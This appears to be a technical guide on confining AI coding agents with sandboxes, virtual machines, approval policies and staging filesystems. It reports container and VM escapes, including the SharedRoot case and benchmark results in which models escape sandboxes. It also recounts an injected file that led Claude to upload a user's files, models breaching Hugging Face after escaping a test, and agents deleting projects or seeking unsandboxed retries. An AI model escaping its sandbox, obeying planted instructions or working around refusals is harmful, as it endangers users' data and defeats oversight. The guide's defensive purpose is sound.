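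Users may have good reason to open the socket, such as a project whose tests need a database that runs in a container. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests adding `docker *` to the list of commands that run outside it. Commands that remain in the sandbox still can't reach the socket. But the agent can use `docker` to request any container, and the only remaining checks are the harness's permission rules and Maya's approval.

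Maya has safer options. If the agent only needs a database, she can start the container herself and let the agent connect only to the database. She could also use Docker's rootless mode, which runs the service under her own account. This mode protects the system's files, but the service can still read her SSH key. If the agent has to build and start containers itself, a virtual machine with its own Docker service is best.

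The harness is also a privileged service. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. An injected instruction or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, avoided this by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so no process outside the machine had the authority to exempt a command.

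SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes a different problem, which the security company Armadin found in Cowork for Windows. A program already running on the computer could get Cowork's virtual machine service to run commands as root inside the virtual machine and to lift its network limits. Anthropic doesn't consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

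That is a fair answer for the user's own files, since unconfined code on the host can usually read them anyway. It is weaker if the code on the host is in a sandbox, for example because another company's agent started it. A service that accepted that code's requests could give it network access that its sandbox denied.

### Directories on another user's search path

Anthropic warns that if an agent can write to directories on the search path or to system configuration directories, code may run with the rights of other users or system processes. On a personal computer, the other user is usually root. Root's search path often includes `/usr/local/bin`, where administrators put programs that didn't come with the system. On Macs, the package manager Homebrew gives the user who installed it write access to its program directory, so an unsandboxed command can replace a program there without a password.

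Limiting the agent's writes to its workspace blocks these changes. Administrators can also protect root by limiting its search path to directories that only root can write to. Root's scheduled jobs need the same limit, because a job that names a program without its full path runs the first copy found in the search path.

On the shared server, Maya and Tom could make `/srv/tools/bin` read-only for their own accounts and have a separate account install new versions after one of them reviews the change. Maya's agent would then edit a copy in her project.

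### Privileged containers and shared host directories

Docker's `--privileged` option turns off most of a container's restrictions and gives it access to the host's devices, including its disks. Users often turn it on because a program won't run inside the container. A common example is the sandboxing tool Bubblewrap, which a container may stop from creating namespaces. The option lets Bubblewrap run but removes most of the isolation between the container and the host.

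The `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting is another way to run Claude Code's sandbox in an ordinary container. Anthropic says this considerably weakens the sandbox and that users should turn it on only if something else provides the isolation. It is still the better of the two options, as long as the container shares only the project with the host.

Unless Docker has been set to translate user IDs, root in a container also has user ID 0 on the host. If the container can write to a shared host directory, its root account can change files there that belong to the host's root. Maya can reduce this risk by running the agent as an ordinary user inside the container and turning on Docker's `no-new-privileges` option, which is off by default. She should never share her home directory, the top of the host's filesystem or the Docker socket with the container.

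Marchand and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether models could find and use weaknesses like these. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers added on purpose. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still confined. A model succeeded if it could read a particular file outside the container.

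Models could exploit configuration mistakes, such as privileged containers, writable host directories and exposed Docker services, as well as some known flaws in container software and the kernel. In the first experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half their attempts but never on the hardest tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Its token budget was 40 times as large, so longer attempts may explain part of the improvement.

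These results don't show that models can escape from a carefully configured and fully updated container. Every task had a known way out, the model knew that it was supposed to escape, and nobody was monitoring it. But during development, models also found four routes that the researchers had left open by accident, two of which used default login credentials. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. A user who relies on a container should therefore expect a capable agent to find a configuration mistake if it looks for one.

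### User namespaces and kernel flaws

Process sandboxes and containers depend on the host's kernel, and updates fix its known flaws. Administrators can also block ordinary programs from reaching kernel code they don't need, though there is disagreement about user namespaces.

The administrator rights that bubblewrap gets inside a user namespace also let ordinary users reach kernel code that only root could use before, such as the code that configures networks. The effects of that code are meant to stay inside the namespace, but a bug in it may let a program corrupt memory that the whole kernel shares and become root on the machine.

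CVE-2026-46331 is a recent example. This flaw in Linux's code for editing network packets meant that a write could alter shared file data in memory instead of a private copy. Researchers at the company Accomplish AI used it in an attack on Claude Cowork. Their co-founder Or Hiltch told The Hacker News that the namespaces gave an ordinary user the administrator right that the exploit required. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) reports severity scores of 7.8 out of 10 from the Linux kernel's developers and 6.7 from Ubuntu, and attributes the difference to different assumptions about what an attacker needs first.

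Ubuntu restricts user namespaces because most programs never need one and any malicious program can try to create one. Oren Yomtov, who led the Accomplish research, argues that similar flaws appear in Linux's networking code so often that there is probably always an unpatched one. If he is right, updates alone are not enough, and keeping ordinary users from reaching that code is worth some inconvenience.

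The argument against a complete ban is that sandboxes need these namespaces too. Without them, bubblewrap has to run as setuid root, and a bug in it could then give any user root access. Web browsers also use user namespaces to confine the pages they load. A ban would protect Maya from some kernel exploits, but if it led her to run her agent with no sandbox, she would be exposed to the everyday deletions that cause far more of the reported losses.

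The AppArmor profile that exempts only `bwrap` is a compromise. According to Anthropic, the profile doesn't apply to commands inside the sandbox. It still weakens the restriction somewhat, because any account that can run `bwrap` can use it to create a namespace.

A harness can recover part of the protection with bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option, which stops the sandboxed command from creating further user namespaces. Some browser tests will then fail, because the browser can't set up its own sandbox. On Maya's laptop, it's probably best to keep Ubuntu's restriction, exempt `bwrap`, and use this option wherever the project's tools allow it. On a server with many accounts that aren't fully trusted, an administrator might refuse the exemption and use virtual machines or Landlock, which doesn't need namespaces.

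### The whole disk in Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork users connect a folder for the agent to work in. When Cowork runs locally, the agent's commands run in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that in the original version, the chosen folder and the `.claude` folder were the only parts of the host visible to this virtual machine.

On July 23, Accomplish AI published SharedRoot, an escape from the virtual machine on a Mac. According to The Hacker News, the virtual machine could write to the Mac's entire disk, although the disk was visible only to the virtual machine's root account. The agent's commands ran under an account without administrator rights, so they could normally access only the connected folder.

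The researchers became root in the virtual machine by exploiting the packet-editing flaw in its kernel. With the logged-in user's rights, they could then read and change files across the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, and they saw no permission prompt.

Apple's virtualization software did not fail. A virtual machine is supposed to contain even an attacker who becomes root inside it, but here the limit on files depended on the kernel inside the virtual machine. Let $F$ be the folder the user connected and $M$ the part of the host's disk that the virtual machine receives. An attacker with root inside the virtual machine can reach all of $M$, so the safe design is

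$$M = F.$$

With that design, the same kernel flaw would have exposed only the folder the agent could already access. SOCRadar also considers the broad share the most consequential part of the design. Accomplish recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the wider share read-only. A read-only share would prevent changes to the Mac but not the theft of an SSH key.

Anthropic may have accurately described what an ordinary command could see. But it also wrote that the design was meant to make the workspace the only thing a compromised Claude could reach, and the version Accomplish tested didn't achieve this.

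Reports disagree about whether Anthropic fixed the problem. The Hacker News cites Accomplish's estimate that about 500,000 macOS users were affected before a patch, but the same article says Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* also says there was no direct fix. A later version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the local escape. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls the problem partially mitigated.

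These accounts are consistent if "patched" refers to the new default. People who moved to the cloud version no longer depended on the local virtual machine, but those who chose to run Cowork locally were still exposed in late July.

By October, Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic was describing the cloud design as the new version of Cowork. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the virtual machine runs in the cloud and the desktop app handles its requests for files on the user's device. Rieseberg attributes the change to complaints about disk space, battery life and performance, and to work stopping when users closed their laptops. He says that the old virtual machine received only the data that users had explicitly added, which doesn't match Accomplish's account. He doesn't mention a fix for people who still run Cowork locally.

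SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks that used SharedRoot, and the researchers hadn't established whether it worked on Windows. Until Anthropic confirms that the app shares fewer files, users with sensitive files are safer using the cloud version or a separate computer that doesn't hold those files. Anthropic says administrators can limit which folders users attach, but this protects other folders only if the app shares only the attached ones.

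### When to use a separate kernel or machine

Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using a virtual machine as a minimum and adding container restrictions inside it. This is sound advice for containing an attacker, but Maya needs less isolation when she works on her own shop with familiar packages. Any loss there would most likely be accidental, and a process sandbox prevents accidental damage outside the project without a separate kernel.

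The case for a virtual machine gets stronger as the agent reads more untrusted material and as models improve. A malicious package might contain a kernel exploit. An attacker could also use prompt injection to instruct the model to look for a weakness, and the benchmark results suggest that current models can do this cheaply.

| Work | Suitable boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar project, with the user present | Process sandbox | Stops accidents and ordinary install scripts from changing files elsewhere |
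| A task that needs root or Docker | Virtual machine with its own Docker service | Root inside it doesn't have root's rights on the host |
| Unfamiliar code, or unattended work with web access | Virtual machine with a copy of the project | A flaw in its kernel exposes only what the virtual machine contains |
| Software believed to be malicious, or tests of a model's hacking skills | Separate machine with no valuable data and a tightly limited network | A flaw in the virtualization software can't reach the user's files |

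If Maya runs the agent in a virtual machine, she should share only the folder the task requires, run the agent as an ordinary user and keep the virtual machine's kernel up to date. She should check the shared folders and helper services especially closely. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had built itself. SharedRoot fits this pattern because the weakness that exposed the Mac was in how Cowork shared files.

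Stronger isolation also has practical drawbacks. When all of Cowork ran inside the virtual machine, the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop back to the host. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says that file tools, web fetches and local MCP servers now run on the host under the app's permission system, while shell commands run in the virtual machine. Security software on the host can't inspect activity inside the virtual machine, which may be a problem for companies that have to monitor their computers.

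The network needs separate limits whichever boundary Maya chooses. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test through a network service they were allowed to use, then breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Cowork had a smaller failure of the same kind. Its virtual machine could connect to Anthropic's servers because the product needed them. A file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

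## Handling blocked commands and undoing changes

A sandbox that blocks harmful file access will sometimes block ordinary work too. Suppose Maya's agent runs `pytest -q`, and a test plugin tries to save screenshots in `/home/maya/.cache/shop-tests`. That directory is outside the write scope, so the kernel refuses the write and the tests fail. The write is harmless, but the agent can't finish its task while it's blocked.

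The easiest fix is to change the command. If the plugin can save its screenshots inside the project, Maya doesn't have to loosen any rule. Anthropic suggests a similar fix for Jest, a JavaScript test runner. Jest can use a file-watching program that doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, but the `--no-watchman` option makes Jest run without it.

### Four ways to let a command through

If changing the command doesn't help, Maya can add one path to the write scope, exclude the program from the sandbox, approve running the blocked command again outside the sandbox, or let a second model decide.

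These options give the command very different amounts of access. Let $W$ be the current write scope, $Q$ the screenshot directory with everything in it, and $U$ everything that Maya's account can change. Then

$$W_{\text{widened}} = W \cup Q, \qquad W_{\text{unsandboxed}} = U.$$

The tests need only $Q$, but a retry gives them $U$, which includes her `.bashrc` and all her other projects. The retry also removes the sandbox's limits on reading and network access.

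| Response | What the command can then reach | How long the change lasts | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one path | The old scope and that path | Until Maya removes the path, for every sandboxed command | The same tool keeps needing the same directory |
| Exclude a program | Everything Maya can | Every time the agent runs that program | The program can't work in a sandbox, and Maya trusts everything it can do |
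| Approve an unsandboxed retry | Everything Maya can | One run, unless she also tells the harness not to ask again | A rare command that she understands completely |
| Let a model decide | Whatever the request asks for, often everything Maya can | One action | Long sessions in which a person can't answer every request |

Adding a path is usually best, as long as no program outside the sandbox runs files from it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly recommends that Codex users add narrow writable directories or narrow command rules if routine actions keep needing approval.

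In May, OpenAI (2026) published settings from its own use of Codex that make all of `~/development` writable. This avoids many approval prompts for people who work on several projects, but an install script in one project can then damage another. The company's rules for commands outside the sandbox are much narrower. One lets the agent use `gh` to view and list proposed code changes on GitHub, but doesn't cover other `gh` commands.

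### How repeated prompts lead people to switch protection off

Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 41 involved a sandbox that didn't fit the work, for example because it blocked programs that needed the graphics processor. Uninformative approval prompts were a factor in 31 reports, and automatic approval was a factor in 80.

The causes overlap, so the counts don't show how many users gave up on a sandbox because of its prompts, but individual reports show how it can happen. Codex's sandbox on macOS blocked two common test runners, which pushed users toward an option that turns off the sandbox and the approval prompts. One Claude Code user approved several deletions of configuration files without reading the prompts. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

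Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't always reveal what a command will do. One version of Codex showed only the first command in a chain, and even a command shown in full can run a script whose effects aren't visible in the prompt. The option to stop asking can also allow too much. In one test, Codex asked to change a single file with `sed -i` and offered to allow every later command that started the same way, which would permit edits to any file.

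Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In OpenAI's internal use of Codex, for example, a reviewing model refused only 7 of 720 requests to act outside the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). If the model was right each time, a person answering the same requests would have seen about 103 prompts for each one that deserved a refusal, and few people would still be reading closely after that many.

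They also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything, this rule removes most of the sandbox's protection.

A harness shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign that the user wants fewer limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Some users do supervise by interrupting the agent instead of answering prompts, but this only works while they are watching. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

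### Settings that forbid unsandboxed retries

When the sandbox blocks a command in Claude Code, the harness prompts the model to analyze the failure. The model may then request a retry with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. The request goes through the normal permission rules, so Maya usually has to approve it.

If she has already told Claude Code to run all shell commands without asking, those rules may approve the retry too. One of the 290 reports describes this happening without any prompt. Maya can close the gap with this setting:

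```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, Claude Code then ignores the parameter. Commands listed in `excludedCommands` still run outside the sandbox, so Maya should check that list too.

In Codex, setting `approval_policy` to `"never"` stops all approval prompts, and the agent has to work within its sandbox. The same setting is dangerous in full-access mode, because commands then run without a sandbox or user approval. OpenAI also offers a granular policy, in which setting `sandbox_approval` to `false` rejects requests to leave the sandbox, while other kinds of request can still reach the user.

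An administrator can also stop users from choosing full access. OpenAI does this internally by setting `allowed_sandbox_modes` to permit only read-only and workspace-write. Command rules can still let particular programs run outside the sandbox, so an administrator has to review those too.

Forbidding retries is the right choice for unattended work. The agent can report the failure, and Maya can add a path when she returns. In the meantime, the agent may try another approach, which can be hard to judge from its messages. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and then couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach still respected the limit. If the operating system enforces the limit, it applies to the new approach too.

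### What OpenAI's automatic reviewer checks

Codex's Auto-review sends approval requests to a second agent instead of the user. It handles requests to run a command outside the sandbox, edit files outside the writable directories, or make a blocked network connection, and some requests to use other tools. Auto-review doesn't give the main agent any standing permission.

The reviewer sees the proposed action and a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages and relevant tool results but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing information with read-only checks, but rarely does. It looks for four kinds of danger:

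- sending private data or passwords to an untrusted destination
- searching for passwords, tokens or other login material
- weakening security broadly or permanently
- destroying data in a way that may be irreversible

Under its policy, the reviewer refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user's authorization is clear enough and no rule forbids them. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy permits them. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

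When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the main agent why and instructs it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a safer method or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again.

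Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer method in 4 cases and stopped to ask in 3.

The reviewer, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking, was less reliable on actions that should be refused. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent was overeager, for example by making an irreversible change nobody had asked for. It caught 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads. That rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they considered many of the missed cases minor. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. Its testers also found ways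 to mislead the reviewer.

Auto-review makes long sessions practical, but a deny rule, not auto-review, should control whether an agent can read Maya's SSH key, because the rule gives the same result every time. Auto-review also doesn't check a command that deletes `src`, because the command doesn't need to leave the sandbox.

### Staging changes with YoloFS

Approval prompts and Auto-review both require a decision before the command runs, when its effects may be unclear. Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS lets the command run first but keeps its file changes separate from the real files. The user later accepts or rejects the changes.

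YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits on top of the existing one. Each of the agent's commands runs in a mount namespace where YoloFS is the whole disk. When a command changes a file, YoloFS does the following:

1. It copies the original into a separate store and lets the command change the copy. This is called copy-on-write.
2. It records in memory that the agent's commands should find the changed copy at that path. For a deletion, it records that the path is empty. For a renamed file, it records the new location without copying the contents.
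3. It adds the change to a journal on disk, so it can restore the session after a crash.

Let $B(p)$ be the real contents at path $p$, and let $S(p)$ be the staged result, which may be that the file no longer exists. The agent's commands see

$$V(p) = \begin{cases} S(p) & \text{if a staged change affects } p, \\ B(p) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Programs outside YoloFS still see $B(p)$. At the end of the session, Maya reviews the list of changed files. If she commits the changes, YoloFS applies them to the real files, and $B(p)$ becomes $V(p)$. If she aborts the session, YoloFS discards the changes. This commit is separate from a Git commit. The agent can't commit or abort its own changes, because the kernel rejects those requests from any process inside YoloFS.

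### Why a staged cron job doesn't run

Suppose the agent adds a job to Maya's crontab, a line to her `.bashrc` and a command to the project's `pre-commit` hook.

| File | What the agent's commands see | What programs outside YoloFS see before Maya commits |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's crontab | The table with the new job | The old table |
| `/home/maya/.bashrc` | The file with the new line | The old file |
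| `/home/maya/shop/.git/hooks/pre-commit` | The changed hook | The old hook |

The cron daemon started outside YoloFS, so it reads the real crontab directory. That directory's modification time hasn't changed, so cron doesn't reload anything. Maya's next terminal also reads the old `.bashrc`, and Git runs the old hook when she commits her own work.

Staging therefore protects workspace files that a write scope must leave writable, including hooks, editor tasks and installed packages, without a list of protected paths. The review also includes `.git` and the files that Git ignores.

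The protection ends when Maya commits. If she overlooks the new cron job, cron will load it within a minute. Before she commits, the agent's later commands can run a staged startup file, though any files they change are staged too.

Staging doesn't cover changes that systemd, Docker or another service outside YoloFS makes for the agent, so Maya still has to block their sockets. She should also check whether the harness's built-in file tools go through YoloFS, because a tool that edits the real file directly would bypass staging.

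### Snapshots after each command

If Maya could only accept or reject a whole session, one bad command could force her to discard hours of good work. YoloFS therefore takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files that command changed.

Suppose one command fixes `cart.py` and the next, `make clean`, unexpectedly deletes `src`. When the agent sees the deletion, it can return to the snapshot taken between the two commands, which includes the fix. Zhong and colleagues call this traveling. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so Maya can still see what happened, and the agent can restore them if traveling was a mistake.

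A snapshot is only a marker in the journal. If the agent later changes a file that an earlier snapshot needs, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. The kernel uses only the current view to find files, so ordinary file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. In the researchers' test setup, OverlayFS, a standard Linux filesystem that stacks layers of changes, couldn't create more than about 50 snapshots.

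### Asking about a path when a command needs it

An undo can't make a secret private again, so YoloFS checks sensitive access before it happens. Each path can have one of five policies:

- `allow` permits all access.
- `read-only` permits reading and running files but not changing them.
- `write-ask` permits reading and running files but asks before a change.
- `ask` asks before any access.
- `deny` blocks all access.

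These policies can't give the agent more access than Maya has. A path without its own policy takes the one from the nearest directory above it.

By default, YoloFS prompts the user before a command accesses the home directory. If a malicious dependency tries to read Maya's SSH key during a `cargo build`, YoloFS pauses the program and shows her the path, the operation and the program's name. She can deny the access and tell YoloFS not to prompt her again. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS blocks the access.

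This request is much easier to judge than a request to run the build. Maya's answer also applies to the path no matter which command tries to use it, so the agent can't get around it by rewording the command. The new rule takes effect immediately, whereas with Landlock, allowing an unforeseen path means restarting the command.

### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues first tested whether an agent would notice damage from a command with a harmless-sounding name. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine operation, such as formatting code or cleaning up a build, also deleted or overwrote files. The harmful code was in readable scripts, chains of scripts or compiled programs.

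The researchers ran Claude Code 2.1.45 with and without YoloFS and compared it with three other harnesses: Gemini CLI 0.29.0, Codex 0.101.0 and Copilot CLI 0.0.411. Claude Code and Copilot both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex used GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI used a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The agents weren't told to look for damage.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In one, it saw that a formatter had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents. It restored the earlier snapshot, read the script and identified it as destructive. In the other 3 tasks, it accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, a deployment script had deleted the source directory, and the agent considered this normal. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

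Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Gemini let it happen in 9 and couldn't run the command in 2. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, but Codex then asked to run them outside the sandbox. This wasn't counted as protection because the prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do.

### Prompts during routine work

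The second experiment used 112 routine tasks, each with one file operation inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link. The researchers used the same products and versions and counted every time the user had to act.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| User actions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
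| Tool calls per task | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The total across all 112 tasks was about 45 user actions with YoloFS and about 100 with plain Claude Code. YoloFS never prompted the user about work inside the project.

Codex needed user action as rarely as YoloFS because it allowed writes in the project and asked when a command had to leave the sandbox. It used more tool calls because it often ran a command twice, once inside the sandbox and once outside. Since the number of prompts was the same, the advantage of YoloFS over Codex is what the user gets to decide.

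Plain Claude Code asked about most shell commands, which suggests that its optional sandbox was off. With the sandbox on, Claude Code can run commands inside the project without asking, so the difference from YoloFS would probably be smaller.

### How far to trust the results

The damage tests used projects of only 10 to 41 lines. When a formatter deletes two of the few files in a project, the loss is easy to notice. Installing packages in a real project can change thousands of files, and an agent or a person could easily miss one harmful change among them. Eleven tasks are also too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

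In the experiments, a program answered the prompts in place of people. It chose "allow" every time, and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The results therefore show how often YoloFS asks, but not whether people would refuse the right requests. Users may also tire of the final review instead of the prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. Reviewing a long list of staged files every evening could also make people more likely to approve changes.

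YoloFS also adds 2,700 lines of C to the kernel. A bug in that code could damage files or give an attacker control of the machine, and the code has been used far less than bubblewrap or Landlock. YoloFS supports only two Linux versions, 6.8 and 7.0. Performance is less of a concern, because in a test that repeatedly rebuilt the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary filesystem, apart from 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

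Undoing changes can't make a leaked password secret again, and YoloFS doesn't prompt about files in the project by default, so Maya would need her own rule for `.env`. She would also need network limits, since YoloFS can't reverse an upload or restore a database on another machine.

### Giving the decision to an independent model

Wu and colleagues' Caper also runs a command before deciding whether to keep its effects, but an independent model makes the decision. Caper takes a snapshot of a container, runs the command there without network access and records its system calls. It summarizes the record in a short report on changed files, secrets read and attempted connections. The model compares this report with the user's task and is instructed to check for changes that would take effect at a later build, commit or startup. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot and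 gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues extended the YoloFS damage tests to 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe task that used the same command but harmless code. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe ones. Each of six other systems, including YoloFS, let harm through in at least 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. In real use, a YoloFS user could still reject such changes before committing them, but the result suggests Maya shouldn't count on the agent to find its own mistakes. The researchers designed both Caper and the extended test, and ran each task once.

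### Sandlock and ordinary copies

*Sandlock* offers a simpler form of staging, without root or a new kernel filesystem. Its supervisor intercepts file operations and redirects writes to a separate directory. When the command ends, the user can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry-run option previews the changes.

Sandlock's copy-on-write feature suits a single risky command, such as an unfamiliar install script. YoloFS is better for a long session because the agent can return to the state after any earlier command. Neither can undo network effects. Sandlock's published tests don't measure how well or how fast its copy-on-write feature works.

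Maya can get part of the same benefit with tools she already has. Before a session, she can push her Git commits to another machine and copy the project, including uncommitted and ignored files, to a directory outside the agent's write scope. If the agent damages the project, she loses only what changed since the copy. Copies don't keep a planted hook from running, but periodic copies would have saved the 11.5 hours of uncommitted work that the Gemini CLI user lost.

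## Testing the limits and responding to a breach

A file policy does nothing if the sandbox that enforces it never starts, and this failure is hard to notice during ordinary work. The policy allows Maya's agent to edit `cart.py` and run the tests, so both work the same whether or not the sandbox is on.

### Sandboxes that fail to start

If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default only warns the user and carries on without it, as Anthropic documented in May 2026. In the configuration that Anthropic gives for organizations that require the sandbox, `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead:

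```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last line blocks unsandboxed retries only while the sandbox is running, so it isn't enough on its own. Claude Code checks for bubblewrap only at startup, so Maya has to restart Claude Code after installing the package.

Codex is more cautious in some cases. If bubblewrap is missing, Codex uses a bundled copy and, according to OpenAI, shows a warning at startup. On WSL1, which can't run bubblewrap, Codex rejects shell commands that need the sandbox, according to the developer notes *linux sandbox*.

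### Sandboxes that start with weaker limits

Inside an ordinary container, bubblewrap may be unable to create a fresh `/proc`, the directory through which Linux describes running processes. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting works around this by giving sandboxed commands the container's own `/proc`. The commands can then see other processes in the container, including their command lines, which sometimes contain passwords. A test that only tries to write files wouldn't detect this exposure. Maya can check for it by having the agent list the running processes. In the normal sandbox, the list shouldn't include the harness or her other programs.

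Older kernels can weaken a Landlock sandbox without an error. Salaün recommends that a program ask the kernel which restrictions it supports and drop the rest. If $H$ is the set of actions the program wants to control and $K$ is the set the kernel can control, the ruleset covers only

$$H \cap K.$$

The program also skips any rule that has no supported actions left. A ruleset written to block Docker's socket would therefore load normally on a kernel that can't block socket connections, and commands could still connect to it.

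Before version 8 of the Landlock interface, a ruleset applies only to the thread that sets it and that thread's later children, so a program that is already running several threads can leave some of them unrestricted. The kernel log contains "landlock: Up and running" if Landlock is on, but that line doesn't show which restrictions a particular sandbox uses.

### A harmless test plan

Maya can test her policy on Linux without touching anything valuable. She first creates a dummy secret, `~/.ssh/dummy-secret`, in a directory her policy blocks. She also makes sure her crontab contains at least one harmless job, since an empty crontab would look the same as a blocked one.

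Next, she should run the shell probes in her own terminal, where they should all succeed, and then delete the files they create. If `docker version` can't reach the Docker service from her terminal, for example, its failure in the sandbox doesn't show that the sandbox blocked it.

| Probe, run by the agent | Expected result | Meaning of failure |
|---|---|---|
| `touch probe-ok` in the project | The file appears | Commands may not be running at all, so the other refusals mean little |
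| `touch ~/sandbox-probe` | Refused | The sandbox is off, or the write scope includes the home directory |
| A project script that starts Python, which creates `~/sandbox-probe` | Refused | The limit doesn't cover child processes |
| `touch probe-link`, where `probe-link` is a symbolic link to `~/sandbox-probe` | Refused | The limit checks the path as written, not where it leads |
| A Python script that prints `~/.ssh/dummy-secret` | Refused, or the file seems to be missing | Commands can probably read the real key too |
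| The same file, opened with the built-in file tool | Refused | The file tools need their own deny rule |
| `touch .git/hooks/probe` | Refused | A command could plant a Git hook |
| `crontab -l` | Maya's job doesn't appear | The `crontab` helper kept its extra rights, perhaps because it ran outside the sandbox |
| `docker version` | No answer from the Docker service | A command could use Docker to change files anywhere on the computer |
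| `sleep 3127 &`, after which Maya ends the session | No such process remains | A background process can keep changing the project |

The unusual number in the last probe makes the process easy to find with `pgrep -af 3127`. The probe that tries to read the secret needs a Python script because Claude Code might refuse a `cat` command based on its text, which wouldn't test the sandbox. To check `no_new_privs` directly, the agent can run `grep NoNewPrivs /proc/self/status`, which should show a value of 1.

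Maya should look for the files from her own terminal instead of relying on the agent's report. Some sandboxes accept a write into a private temporary directory, so a command can succeed without changing the real disk.

Codex has a command that runs a probe in its sandbox without involving a model. OpenAI documents versions for `macos`, `linux` and `windows`. For Maya's profile, a test would be:

```
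codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile shop touch /home/maya/sandbox-probe
```

This gives repeatable results, but it tests only the profile she names, so it could pass even if a leftover `sandbox_mode` setting made her real sessions ignore that profile. She should also ask the agent to run the probes in a normal session.

For Claude Code, Anthropic advises asking Claude to run the probes, because commands typed at the `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude asks to retry a blocked probe outside the sandbox, Maya should decline. An allow rule that matches the command can approve the retry without asking her, so if a probe succeeds, she should check the session for a retry outside the sandbox before concluding that the sandbox failed.

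Disabling retries on the command line for a test session would prevent this, but it also makes Claude Code ignore project settings that loosen the sandbox. The test could then miss a dangerous entry that applies in Maya's everyday sessions.

It makes sense to repeat the tests after updating the harness or kernel or changing a settings file. Some projects automate this. claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* describes a test command that returns an error code if any check fails or any probe escapes, so a CI system can run it on every change. A pass on the CI server doesn't show that the sandbox works on Maya's laptop, though.

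### What a passed test does not prove

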